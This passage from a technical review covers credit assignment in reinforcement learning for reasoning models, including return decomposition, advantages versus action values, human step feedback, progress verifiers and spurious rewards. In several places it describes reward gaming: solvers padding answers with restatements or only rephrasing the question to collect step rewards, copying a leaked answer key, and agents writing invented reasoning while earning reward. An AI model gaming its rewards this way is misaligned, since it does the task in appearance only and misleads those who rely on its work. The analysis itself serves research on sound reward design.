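Yet a division can satisfy the condition and still be useless for assigning credit to individual steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that spreads the return uniformly over all steps. If a successful ten-step solution earns a return of 1, every step gets 0.1, including both an error and the later step that repaired it.

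Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore ask which division is best, and their criterion is that a step's reward should leave nothing more to expect afterwards. They prove that, for a given policy, this happens exactly when each expected step reward equals the change in action value:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

For the solver, a sound first step immediately earns 0.8, a restatement 0.5 and an error 0.1. After the sound step, the rest of the attempt earns +0.2 if the answer is right and −0.8 if it is wrong, so the total is still 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected later reward is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the learner can judge a first step by averaging the rewards that arrive with it, without waiting for the noisy result. Subtracting the solver's average of 0.5 from each immediate reward gives the true advantages of +0.3, 0 and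 −0.4.

To estimate these changes, RUDDER trains a neural network to predict an attempt's final return at each step from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is the difference between consecutive predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods, including reward shaping, on artificial tasks with long delays, and that it improved scores on Atari games with delayed rewards. They object that shaping leaves the original delayed reward in place, so learning can remain very slow. This objection is much weaker when the potential is an accurate estimate of the current policy's value, because the expected later rewards are then zero under shaping as well.

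### Advantages keep the goal, action values can change it

Value estimates and step rewards come together in the performance difference lemma, a result from 2002 on which Jia and colleagues rely. It compares any policy π with any reference policy μ:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here J is a policy's expected return without discounting, and Aᵘ is the advantage under μ. The equation means that if π receives Aᵘ as its reward at each step, its expected total reward is exactly how much higher π's expected return is than μ's.

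The lemma follows from potential-based shaping, with the potential set to the value of each situation under μ and to 0 at the end. Over a whole attempt, the shaped rewards add up to the ordinary return minus J(μ), the value of the starting situation. For a single action, the sum of the ordinary reward and the value of the next situation is, on average, the action value under μ by definition, so subtracting the value of the current situation gives the advantage.

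Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximises summed advantages also maximises the original return. The advantages of any policy can therefore serve as step rewards. They already include the outcome reward, so they can replace it. Adding them to the outcome reward counts the outcome twice, but this doesn't change the ranking of policies either. The lemma also explains how a system that mistakenly uses the optimal advantage as a reward can still behave well.

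Some choices of μ are useless. If μ never solves the problem, all its values are 0, so every advantage before the decisive last step is also 0 and the process reward is the same as the outcome reward. Designers of process advantage verifiers, which are models trained to predict such advantages, therefore have to choose μ carefully.

Action values lack this guarantee, as Jia and colleagues prove with a two-move task. The first move earns nothing and leads to room b or room c. The second move earns 1 or 0 in b and 2/3 or 1/2 in c, so the best plan is to enter b and take the 1. The reference policy enters b but then makes the worse move, and it would make the worse move in c too. Under that policy, entering b is worth 0 and entering c is worth 1/2. The table assumes that the learner makes the better move once inside a room.

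| Route | True return | Summed action values | Summed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner rewarded with action values goes through c and loses 1/3 of a point because those rewards count the same return twice. The value of entering c already includes the 1/2 that the reference policy would earn there, and the learner then gets a second reward for earning it. The advantage of the second move subtracts the value already included in the first reward, so the sums match the true returns.

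Even so, entering c has an advantage of 1/2 and entering b has an advantage of 0. The guarantee applies to the total reward, so a learner that looked only at the reward for its first move would choose the wrong room when the step rewards are advantages too.

### Five restatements and a sound step

The same double counting rewards the maths solver for padding. Suppose it restates the problem five times before taking the sound step, and each restatement leaves its chance of success at 0.5. The summed scores up to that point are as follows.

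| Opening | Chance of success afterwards | Summed correctness labels | Summed action values | Summed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step alone | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Five restatements, then the sound step | 0.8 | 6 | 5 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 3.3 | 5 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

Both openings leave the solver equally likely to succeed, but only the advantages add up to the same number for both. The labels and the action values reward the padding, and with fifty restatements their totals would reach 51 and 25.8 respectively. The action values fail even though each one is an accurate forecast of success with no human opinion in it. They work well for comparing alternative steps from the same situation but are unsuitable for adding up.

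Dividing by the number of steps isn't a general fix. The average advantage would be 0.3 for the short opening and 0.05 for the long one, which penalises padding even though the stated goal does not. If the designer does mind the wasted time, it is better to include a penalty in the goal, say by subtracting 0.01 per step. Each restatement then has an advantage of −0.01, and the sums reflect the preference.

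Even without padding, summed correctness labels can favour a solver that succeeds less often. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a chain of 100 steps that is valid only if every step is correct. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 points, but its whole chain is valid with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A solver that produces a flawless chain half the time and otherwise gets 50 steps right averages 75 points, but its chain is valid 50% of the time.

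### Does a learner need step rewards at all?

A designer could avoid these traps by using outcome rewards alone. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning would then take only moderately more data. This weakens the usual objection that it would take far more.

They start with a fixed collection of attempts, each with a record of its total reward but not of its step rewards. From a set of candidate step-reward functions, which must include the true one, they choose the function whose totals best fit the recorded totals. They then fill in the missing step rewards and hand the data to any algorithm that requires them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated return of a policy π is at most a constant times

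$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts and |R| the number of candidate functions. To keep the error constant when attempts become twice as long, the designer needs about eight times as many of them, if nothing else changes. That is a polynomial cost, whereas an exponential one would soon make learning impossible.

The result depends on C(π), the coverage term, which measures how much more often, in the worst case, π takes a particular action in a particular situation than the policy that collected the data did. Suppose the data come from coin flips at 20 forks in a road, and π always turns left. If the situation is only the current fork, the ratio is 2. For whole routes it is 2²⁰, or more than a million, because only one of the possible routes turns left at every fork. Jia and colleagues show that the small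 ratio is enough. Fitted rewards that are too high on one step and too low on another can cancel in the total for one route, but the errors show up in other routes, because many beginnings lead to the same fork and combine with many continuations.

This benefit rarely applies to language models. When each token counts as an action, the situation is the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that coverage then means coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially worse. The bounds for learning from step rewards use the same coverage term and get worse too, so the comparison gives little support to either side.

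The step rewards in this theorem are also true parts of the return. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the true reward of every earlier step is 0, and the learner would gain nothing from a record of those zeros. Human labels on lines of algebra provide a different kind of information, and the theorem doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

Other results show large gaps between the two kinds of feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data. Good coverage again makes outcome rewards almost as informative as step rewards. But the paper also constructs two-step tasks, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where the data needed to learn grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d when the learner sees only the total reward.

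Emadi finds that the effect of an early step on the final result can shrink exponentially with the number of steps that follow. If each later step reduces the difference between a good and a bad early step by a factor η, the difference that step t makes to the final result shrinks like η raised to the power H − t. In an example with a 50-stage semiconductor line, 10,000 tested wafers and η = 0.85, final tests can identify faults only up to about 47 stages back, and doubling the number of wafers would add only about four stages. With η = 0.9, the limit is 72 stages, so final tests suffice. Some tasks therefore nearly require feedback on individual steps, which makes it more important that the feedback measures the right thing.

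### Errors in the scores and in the goal

In practice, a model has to learn the advantages. Jia and colleagues bound the damage from its mistakes. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned scores, C is the coverage of the data behind them, and training falls short of the best total score by at most ε_alg, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

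With ten steps, C = 4 and a typical error of 0.1 per score, the first term is 4, which guarantees nothing when returns lie between 0 and 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a typical error of about 0.0025. Real training may do far better than this worst case, but a proof that assumes exact advantages gives little assurance when the advantages are only rough estimates.

Small errors matter most when they all have the same sign. If a model estimates the advantage of a restatement as +0.02 instead of 0, fifty restatements earn a full point, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A designer can prevent this by keeping the true outcome reward and having the model score situations instead of steps. The score then serves as a potential, and the reward added at each step is the change in score. If each restatement raises the score by 0.02, the last step subtracts the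 whole point. The solver therefore gains nothing overall from the restatements, though the scores can still slow learning.

None of these methods helps when the outcome reward is itself wrong. For the solver with the leaked answer key, copying is the best policy, and it remains so under all of them. An examiner might try to discourage copying by lowering the potential by 5 points as soon as the solver opens the key. The solver would lose 5 points then and get them back when the attempt ended. To deter copying, the examiner has to make the penalty permanent, which changes the goal.

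## What do human judgements of a step measure, and do they train better models?

A person who scores a step might be judging whether it is correct, predicting how well it will turn out, or comparing it with what the learner usually does. The difference matters if a designer wants to add up the scores, because predictions of success behave like action values, while comparisons are closer to advantages. Researchers first studied what these scores mean in experiments where people trained robots and game-playing programs, well before raters began scoring the reasoning of language models.

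### Feedback as a verdict on an action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function Ĥ that predicts the person's score for each action, and then chooses the action with the highest prediction:

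$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$$

The agent ignores all later scores, equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. The trainer has therefore done the credit assignment, and the agent has an ordinary prediction problem. The only remaining difficulty is the trainer's reaction time, so in a task with an action every 150 milliseconds or so, they spread the score from each keypress over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

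Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, and no other method in the comparison learned as fast. The strongest automatic methods had learned nothing after 100 games, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Human judgement helped the agents learn quickly but limited how well they eventually played, although their simple linear model may also have held them back.

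A score that already takes the future into account is "not an exact replacement" for a reward, in Knox and Stone's words, because an agent that summed such scores would count the future twice. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) also point out that people tend to give more positive scores than negative ones. In a task that ends at a goal, a far-sighted agent can therefore collect more approval by going round in circles than by finishing. They found that nearly all earlier projects had discounted future human rewards unusually heavily, and the bias towards positive scores helps to justify that discounting. When they changed the task so that it continued after the agent reached the goal, the problem shrank and far-sighted learning often worked. A maths solution is more like the original task, since no line can earn approval after the final answer.

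### The same step, three different scores

TAMER treats the score as a function of the situation and the action, though Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the learner's past behaviour affects the score. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and scored every move from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the green squares for one group, took a safe but roundabout route for another, and took the best route for a third.

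In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. People who had seen the dog cross the green squares gave the route's first step an average of +9.8, those who had seen it take the roundabout route gave −18.3, and those who had seen it take the best route gave −10.8. Whether the same step scored above or below zero depended on what the dog had done before.

Advantages change sign in the same way. If the maths solver nearly always makes the error, restating the problem has an advantage of about +0.4 (0.5 − 0.1). If it nearly always takes the sound step, the advantage of restating is about −0.3 (0.5 − 0.8).

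The participants' scores fit this pattern only loosely. A dog that keeps taking the roundabout route is behaving as usual, so the advantage of that action is 0, but participants scored it well below 0. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with taking the best route as well as with its past behaviour. Scores also varied a lot between individuals, with a standard deviation above 20 in every group.

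MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on the assumption that people's scores are advantages. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) has no critic and puts the person's score f into the policy gradient in place of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and η for the size of each update. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback exactly equals the advantage. The variant also applies each score to earlier actions. This doesn't change the average update, because the expected advantage of a policy's own later actions is zero.

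TAMER and COACH can respond very differently to the same reward from a trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one reward for this, and it drove forward. TAMER had used the single reward to lower its estimate of the value of staying still, which fell below that of driving forward. Under COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely. In the same study, COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that required combining simpler skills. However, the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew how to exploit COACH's strengths.

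Verdicts of the TAMER kind are useful for choosing between actions in the same situation, but a designer who uses them as rewards can't safely add them up. Scores of the COACH kind can be added up if they all refer to one fixed policy, since the advantages of any policy are valid rewards. But when people give feedback while a learner improves, the policy they compare its actions with keeps changing, so a model trained on all their scores together doesn't predict the advantages of any single policy.

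### The first comparisons in language models

Unlike a robot's trainer, raters who mark a language model's solutions usually see a finished text, and they are asked to judge whether each step is correct. Their labels therefore need not measure either long-term usefulness or improvement.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on steps with training on final answers, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained faulty reasoning, which they called trace error. Training on final answers alone gave about the same rate of wrong answers as training on steps, with much less labelling. Low trace error required feedback on the steps or a reward model that approximated it. They reduced final-answer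 error from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Training on outcomes could approximate human step labels. Reward models trained only to predict whether the final answer was right tended to agree with those labels, apparently because checking the working is an easier way for a model to predict the answer's correctness than solving the problem itself. Later methods rely on the same effect.

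Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits most others. Process feedback may also be preferable where the reasoning itself matters to the user, as in education.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) moved to harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Human raters marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a PRM on these labels and used it to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for majority voting.

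Lightman and colleagues had trained the PRM and the outcome model on different sets of solutions, so they ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and used their large PRM instead of human raters. They trained one reward model on the large PRM's step labels, another on its judgements of whole solutions, and another on checks of the final answer. The model trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size. Training on the large PRM's judgements of whole solutions also worked better than training on final-answer checks, which wrongly count solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the apparent benefit of step labels over final-answer checks therefore comes from more accurate judgements of whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues suspect that results on MATH overstate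 this weakness of final-answer checks.

This was strong evidence that step labels help in choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues left the solver unchanged, so they did not test whether it learns better when it receives the labels as rewards. Setlur and colleagues reported that earlier researchers who used automatically labelled PRMs for reinforcement learning gained only 1–2% over outcome reward models.

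### Rewarding progress under another solver

Setlur and colleagues suspected that these PRMs were measuring the wrong thing. They wanted to reward progress instead, measured with a second solver they call the prover. A step's progress is the difference between the prover's success rate before and after the step, which they estimate from repeated attempts to finish the solution. They train a model, called a process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict this difference, so no person has to label steps.

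The solver in training, π, then learns from outcomes and progress together. If μ is the prover and α sets the weight on progress, the gradient is:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\big(Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

If the solver acts as its own prover, progress adds no new information. Outcome training already weights each step by the solver's own advantage, because subtracting the solver's average from Q leaves the advantage and doesn't change the average gradient. Adding α times this advantage multiplies the gradient by 1 + α, so training makes larger updates in the same direction. With α = 1, the maths solver's advantages of +0.3, 0 and −0.4 become +0.6, 0 and −0.8.

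A different prover can change the gradient's direction, but only because the formula credits each progress score only to the step it scores. If the solver instead maximised the sum of the progress scores, the average gradient would again be the outcome gradient, whichever prover supplied the scores, by the performance difference lemma.

With this shortcut, the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the best. In the earlier two-room task, room b was the better choice, but the reference policy's advantages were 0 for entering b and 1/2 for entering c. Suppose this policy is the prover and the learner has already mastered both rooms. Entering b then scores 1 and entering c scores 2/3 + α/2. If α is above 2/3, training pushes the learner towards c, the worse room.

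### Why the prover should be neither too strong nor too weak

A prover that nearly always fails is as uninformative as one that nearly always succeeds, since both give almost every step an advantage of about 0. Setlur and colleagues adjust the strength by letting a solver make K attempts and keep the best. If a solver succeeds with probability Q and can recognise a right answer, the best of K attempts succeeds with probability

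$$1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

The table applies this formula to the maths solver's usual problem, where its initial chance of success is 0.5, and to a much harder one, where it is 0.02.

| Step | Solver's chance before and after | Advantage under the solver | Under best of 4 | Under best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual problem, sound step | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.30 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Usual problem, error | 0.5 → 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
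| Hard problem, useful step | 0.02 → 0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.25 |
| Hard problem, error | 0.02 → 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

When the prover has 32 attempts, an error barely affects its results on the usual problem, but on the hard problem it gives by far the clearest signal. How strong the prover should be depends on how difficult the problem is for the solver.

Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised learner. The guaranteed improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the solver might take, and shrinks if the prover and solver disagree strongly about which steps are good. Neither condition requires the prover to be better than the solver, so a weaker prover can still improve it.

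They also tried using a strong prover's success rate as the reward, rather than the change in that rate. The solver learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, because a strong prover can still succeed after a restatement, so every restatement earned nearly the full reward.

### What progress rewards gained

The main experiments tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on MATH. Some of these experiments used search, in which the program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. Searching with a PAV was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and using an outcome model to select one. It also reached the same accuracy with less computation, though the paper reports the reduction as a factor of 1.5 to 5 in its summary and 5 to 10 in its results.

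In reinforcement learning, PAV rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Both ended more than 7% ahead of the same models trained on outcome rewards alone, and matched the accuracy of outcome training about six times faster. The smallest model was the best prover for both, even though the solvers overtook it early in training.

Much of the benefit seems to come from exploration. Outcome rewards make every step of a failed attempt less likely, including the good ones, while a PAV can reward a useful step even if the solver later makes a mistake. After training with PAVs, the smaller model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained version did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar.

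These results are good evidence for step rewards that come from outside the solver. They are weak evidence about human labels, because the PAVs were trained on a program's checks of final answers and were compared only with outcome rewards in reinforcement learning. A direct test would train one copy of a solver on human correctness labels and another on progress, then compare their answers and reasoning.

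### Learning step scores from outcomes alone

PAVs need many extra attempts to measure progress. By 2026, researchers had methods that learn to score steps for correctness using only whether each complete solution was right.

Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) present in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. The model reads a solution and, after each step, estimates the probability p that an error has occurred so far. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, giving more weight to the higher ones:

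$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

Training compares only this combined prediction with the known outcome. Suppose the estimates after three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.4 and their maximum is 0.9. With the temperature τ at 1, the formula gives about 0.54, and with τ at 0.2 it gives about 0.87, mostly because of the suspicious last step. Using the maximum instead failed in the researchers' early tests. The last estimate covers the entire solution, so the model learned to produce only that estimate and gave meaningless values for the earlier steps.

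TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision) has a language model write out its checks instead. As Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the model reasons about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but training still reinforces careful checking because it makes a right verdict more likely.

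Both teams tested their models on the error-finding benchmark ProcessBench. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

| Step scorer | Underlying model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcomes of 445,000 solutions | 40.2 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Prompted judge | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
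| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes of 3,200 solutions | 85.2 |

Human labels still outperform LCA, which uses a similar underlying model, by a wide margin, as Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate experiment, LCA nearly matched a model trained on step labels, but the researchers had used human step labels to mark a solution as wrong if any of its steps was wrong. People had therefore already identified the solutions that reached a right answer through bad reasoning, which ordinary outcome labels would miss.

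TIPS scores far above the PRM trained on human labels, but the comparison doesn't show that training on outcomes works better than training on human labels, because the newer model used for TIPS beat that PRM before any TIPS training. Fan and colleagues retrained several rival methods on a closely related model, but none of them used human step labels. Their result does show that a model that can already check reasoning may need very few labels to become much better at it.

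They also give a theoretical reason to expect outcome training to improve step checking. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability P, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the step labels. On the right, the first term is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the step labels are known. If these are 1, 0.47 (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

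The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because an outcome is either correct or incorrect and so the right-hand side can never exceed 1 bit. Identifying the first error in a ten-step solution can take almost 3.5 bits, since there are eleven possible answers, counting "nowhere". The theorem can therefore hold for a model that detects that a solution is wrong but can't locate the error.

One of Fan and colleagues' own experiments showed roughly that pattern. As they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. The gains were also smaller on agent tasks such as web research and customer service, where the average improvement was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent can fail by never taking a necessary action, in which case there may be no invalid step to find.

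Better error detection also made little difference to answer selection. When the thinking model chose between eight solutions, TIPS training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Neither team reported using its step scores to train a solver. Jia, Fang and colleagues call that an open problem, partly because a solver may learn to exploit the scores. The evaluation also still involves human annotators, who marked the errors in ProcessBench. The LCA team used part of that benchmark to choose the temperature.

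### When success rewards bad reasoning

Training that rewards outcomes doesn't correct errors that the outcome fails to reveal. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to act in simple games and an online shop, with the models writing out their reasoning before each move. The reward depended on task success, apart from a small penalty for output in the wrong format. They found that some attempts earned high rewards even though the reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there.

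The reasoning also shrank over 200 rounds of training, from about 307 tokens per response to 90 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Models trained without written reasoning did about as well on the puzzle as models trained with it (20.7% success against 21.5%), and better on a version with unfamiliar symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). In a simpler game with a single choice, models that reasoned did better than those that didn't, including when the researchers reversed the expected pay-offs.

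Wang and colleagues presume that the reward can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they recommend rewards that take the reasoning into account. They left finer-grained versions of such rewards to future work, so their experiments don't show how well those would perform. Their main models were also very small; those used for the puzzles had half a billion parameters.

Outcome credit can be accurate in these cases. If an invented observation has no effect on the agent's next move, its true advantage is 0, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it. Such inventions are harmless if the user only wants the boxes in the right place, but they are a serious defect if someone reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the agent with a harder task.

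## How can a wrong reward produce behaviour that looks correctly credited?

If a maths solver improves after training on step scores, that doesn't prove the scores credited the right steps. Learners have also improved under scores that their designers misinterpreted, under random rewards and under the true reward with its sign reversed. In those cases the improvement came from something else, such as the starting model's abilities or the way the data was collected. A reward can also match the designer's goal throughout training and stop matching it later.

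### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Many systems learn from human preferences. A person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one, and the system fits a score g for each step so that segments with higher totals win more often:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t g(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t g(\sigma_{2,t})\Big)$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the segments. The logistic function turns the difference between their totals into a probability, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Developers usually treat g as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that it is usually closer to something else. In their regret model, people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour:

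$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

V* and Q* are values under the best policy. The optimal advantage, A*, compares an action with the best one available instead of with the policy's average, so it is 0 for a best action and negative for any other.

Suppose a walker loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both earn −2, so a person who counted only rewards would have no preference. The second segment has a regret of 4, because the walker has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Under the regret model, a person prefers the first segment about 98% of the time.

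If people judge this way, g is an estimate of the optimal advantage, and treating it as a reward is a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that the mistake is harmless when the estimate is exact. Their proof covers any reward whose highest value in every situation is 0:

1. No reward is positive, so no policy can earn more than 0.
2. Every situation offers an action worth 0, so a policy that always takes such an action earns exactly 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0 everywhere.
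3. The best achievable action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which is 0. It therefore equals the immediate reward.
4. The best actions are the ones with the highest immediate reward. If that reward is A*, they are the best actions of the original task.

This result does not depend on the discount factor. Using the optimal advantage as the reward also makes learning easier, as potential-based shaping does with a perfect potential. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from estimated optimal advantages than from the true reward.

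Knox and colleagues think this explains why a questionable practice in training chatbots works. The developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained them to maximise the score of each reply on its own. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, which a learner should add up over the whole conversation. But if the scores are optimal advantages, picking the highest-scoring reply is right. The code is the same under either interpretation, so the success of these chatbots can't show which one is correct.

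### How small errors create endless loops

The proof requires the highest score in every situation to be 0, and human preferences don't guarantee that. On Klassen's road, where the learner loses 1 point per move, the optimal advantage is 0 for a forward move and −2 for a backward move. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. A learner that picks the higher-scoring move still goes forward. A learner that adds up the scores gains 1 point every time it goes forward and back, so it never finishes. Comparisons between equally long segments can't reveal the error, because it adds the same amount to both.

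Without discounting, a learner that sums its scores will never finish if any loop back to the same situation has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it will always finish, even in a task where continuing forever would be better. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, comparing a learner that sums its scores with one that picks the highest immediate score. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total for the best loop correctly predicted which would do better, and in the other two both were close to optimal.

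A designer can therefore check for this problem by using the scores both ways and comparing the behaviour. Looking at the highest score in each situation also helps. When the researchers shifted the scores to make the highest one 0 in each situation, both ways of using them performed identically in all 90 grid worlds. They don't recommend the shift as a general fix, because it could change the best policy if the preferences had reflected rewards.

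These experiments used simulated preferences based on the regret model, so they show what would happen if people judged by regret but don't test whether people do. The evidence for the model comes from earlier work by Knox and others, which found that it fitted real human preferences better than the usual assumption did.

A change in the environment can also make the old optimal advantages wrong while the reward stays correct. If a road closes, a learner rewarded for reaching the goal can look for another route, but the old advantages still favour the closed road.

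### Random rewards that improve a language model

Unlike misread preferences, random rewards contain no information about good behaviour, yet they can improve some language models almost as much as correct rewards do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, using GRPO with several rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

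| Which attempts earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random selection, each with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Those that put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained only from informative rewards, and spurious ones often left them no better or made them worse. Spurious rewards also helped less on newer problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did best, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

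GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it treats attempts without a reward as failures. When rewards were random, most of the rewarded attempts were right, but so were most of the unrewarded ones. Reinforcing the first group and discouraging the second cancel out on average, so the number of right answers among the rewarded attempts cannot explain why random rewards worked.

Shao and colleagues found that, before training, 65% of the model's answers included Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. It made a useful habit more common even though the rewards carried no information about which answers were right.

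The researchers could produce gains similar to those from spurious rewards without any training. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which did not already use Python effectively, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code explained only part of the effect of spurious rewards. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong labels still helped on MATH-500.

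### Does clipping supply the missing signal?

These results show what training amplified but not how a random reward could amplify anything. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in a safety feature of GRPO known as clipping. For each token, the algorithm compares its new probability with its old one and calls the ratio r. With A as the attempt's advantage and ε usually set to 0.2, the token contributes

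$$\min\big\{rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big\}$$

to the objective. Once the ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage can't push it any higher, but a negative one can still bring it down. Below 0.8, a negative advantage can't push it any lower, but a positive one can still bring it up. Under random rewards, the average push is therefore downwards above 1.2, upwards below 0.8 and zero in between.

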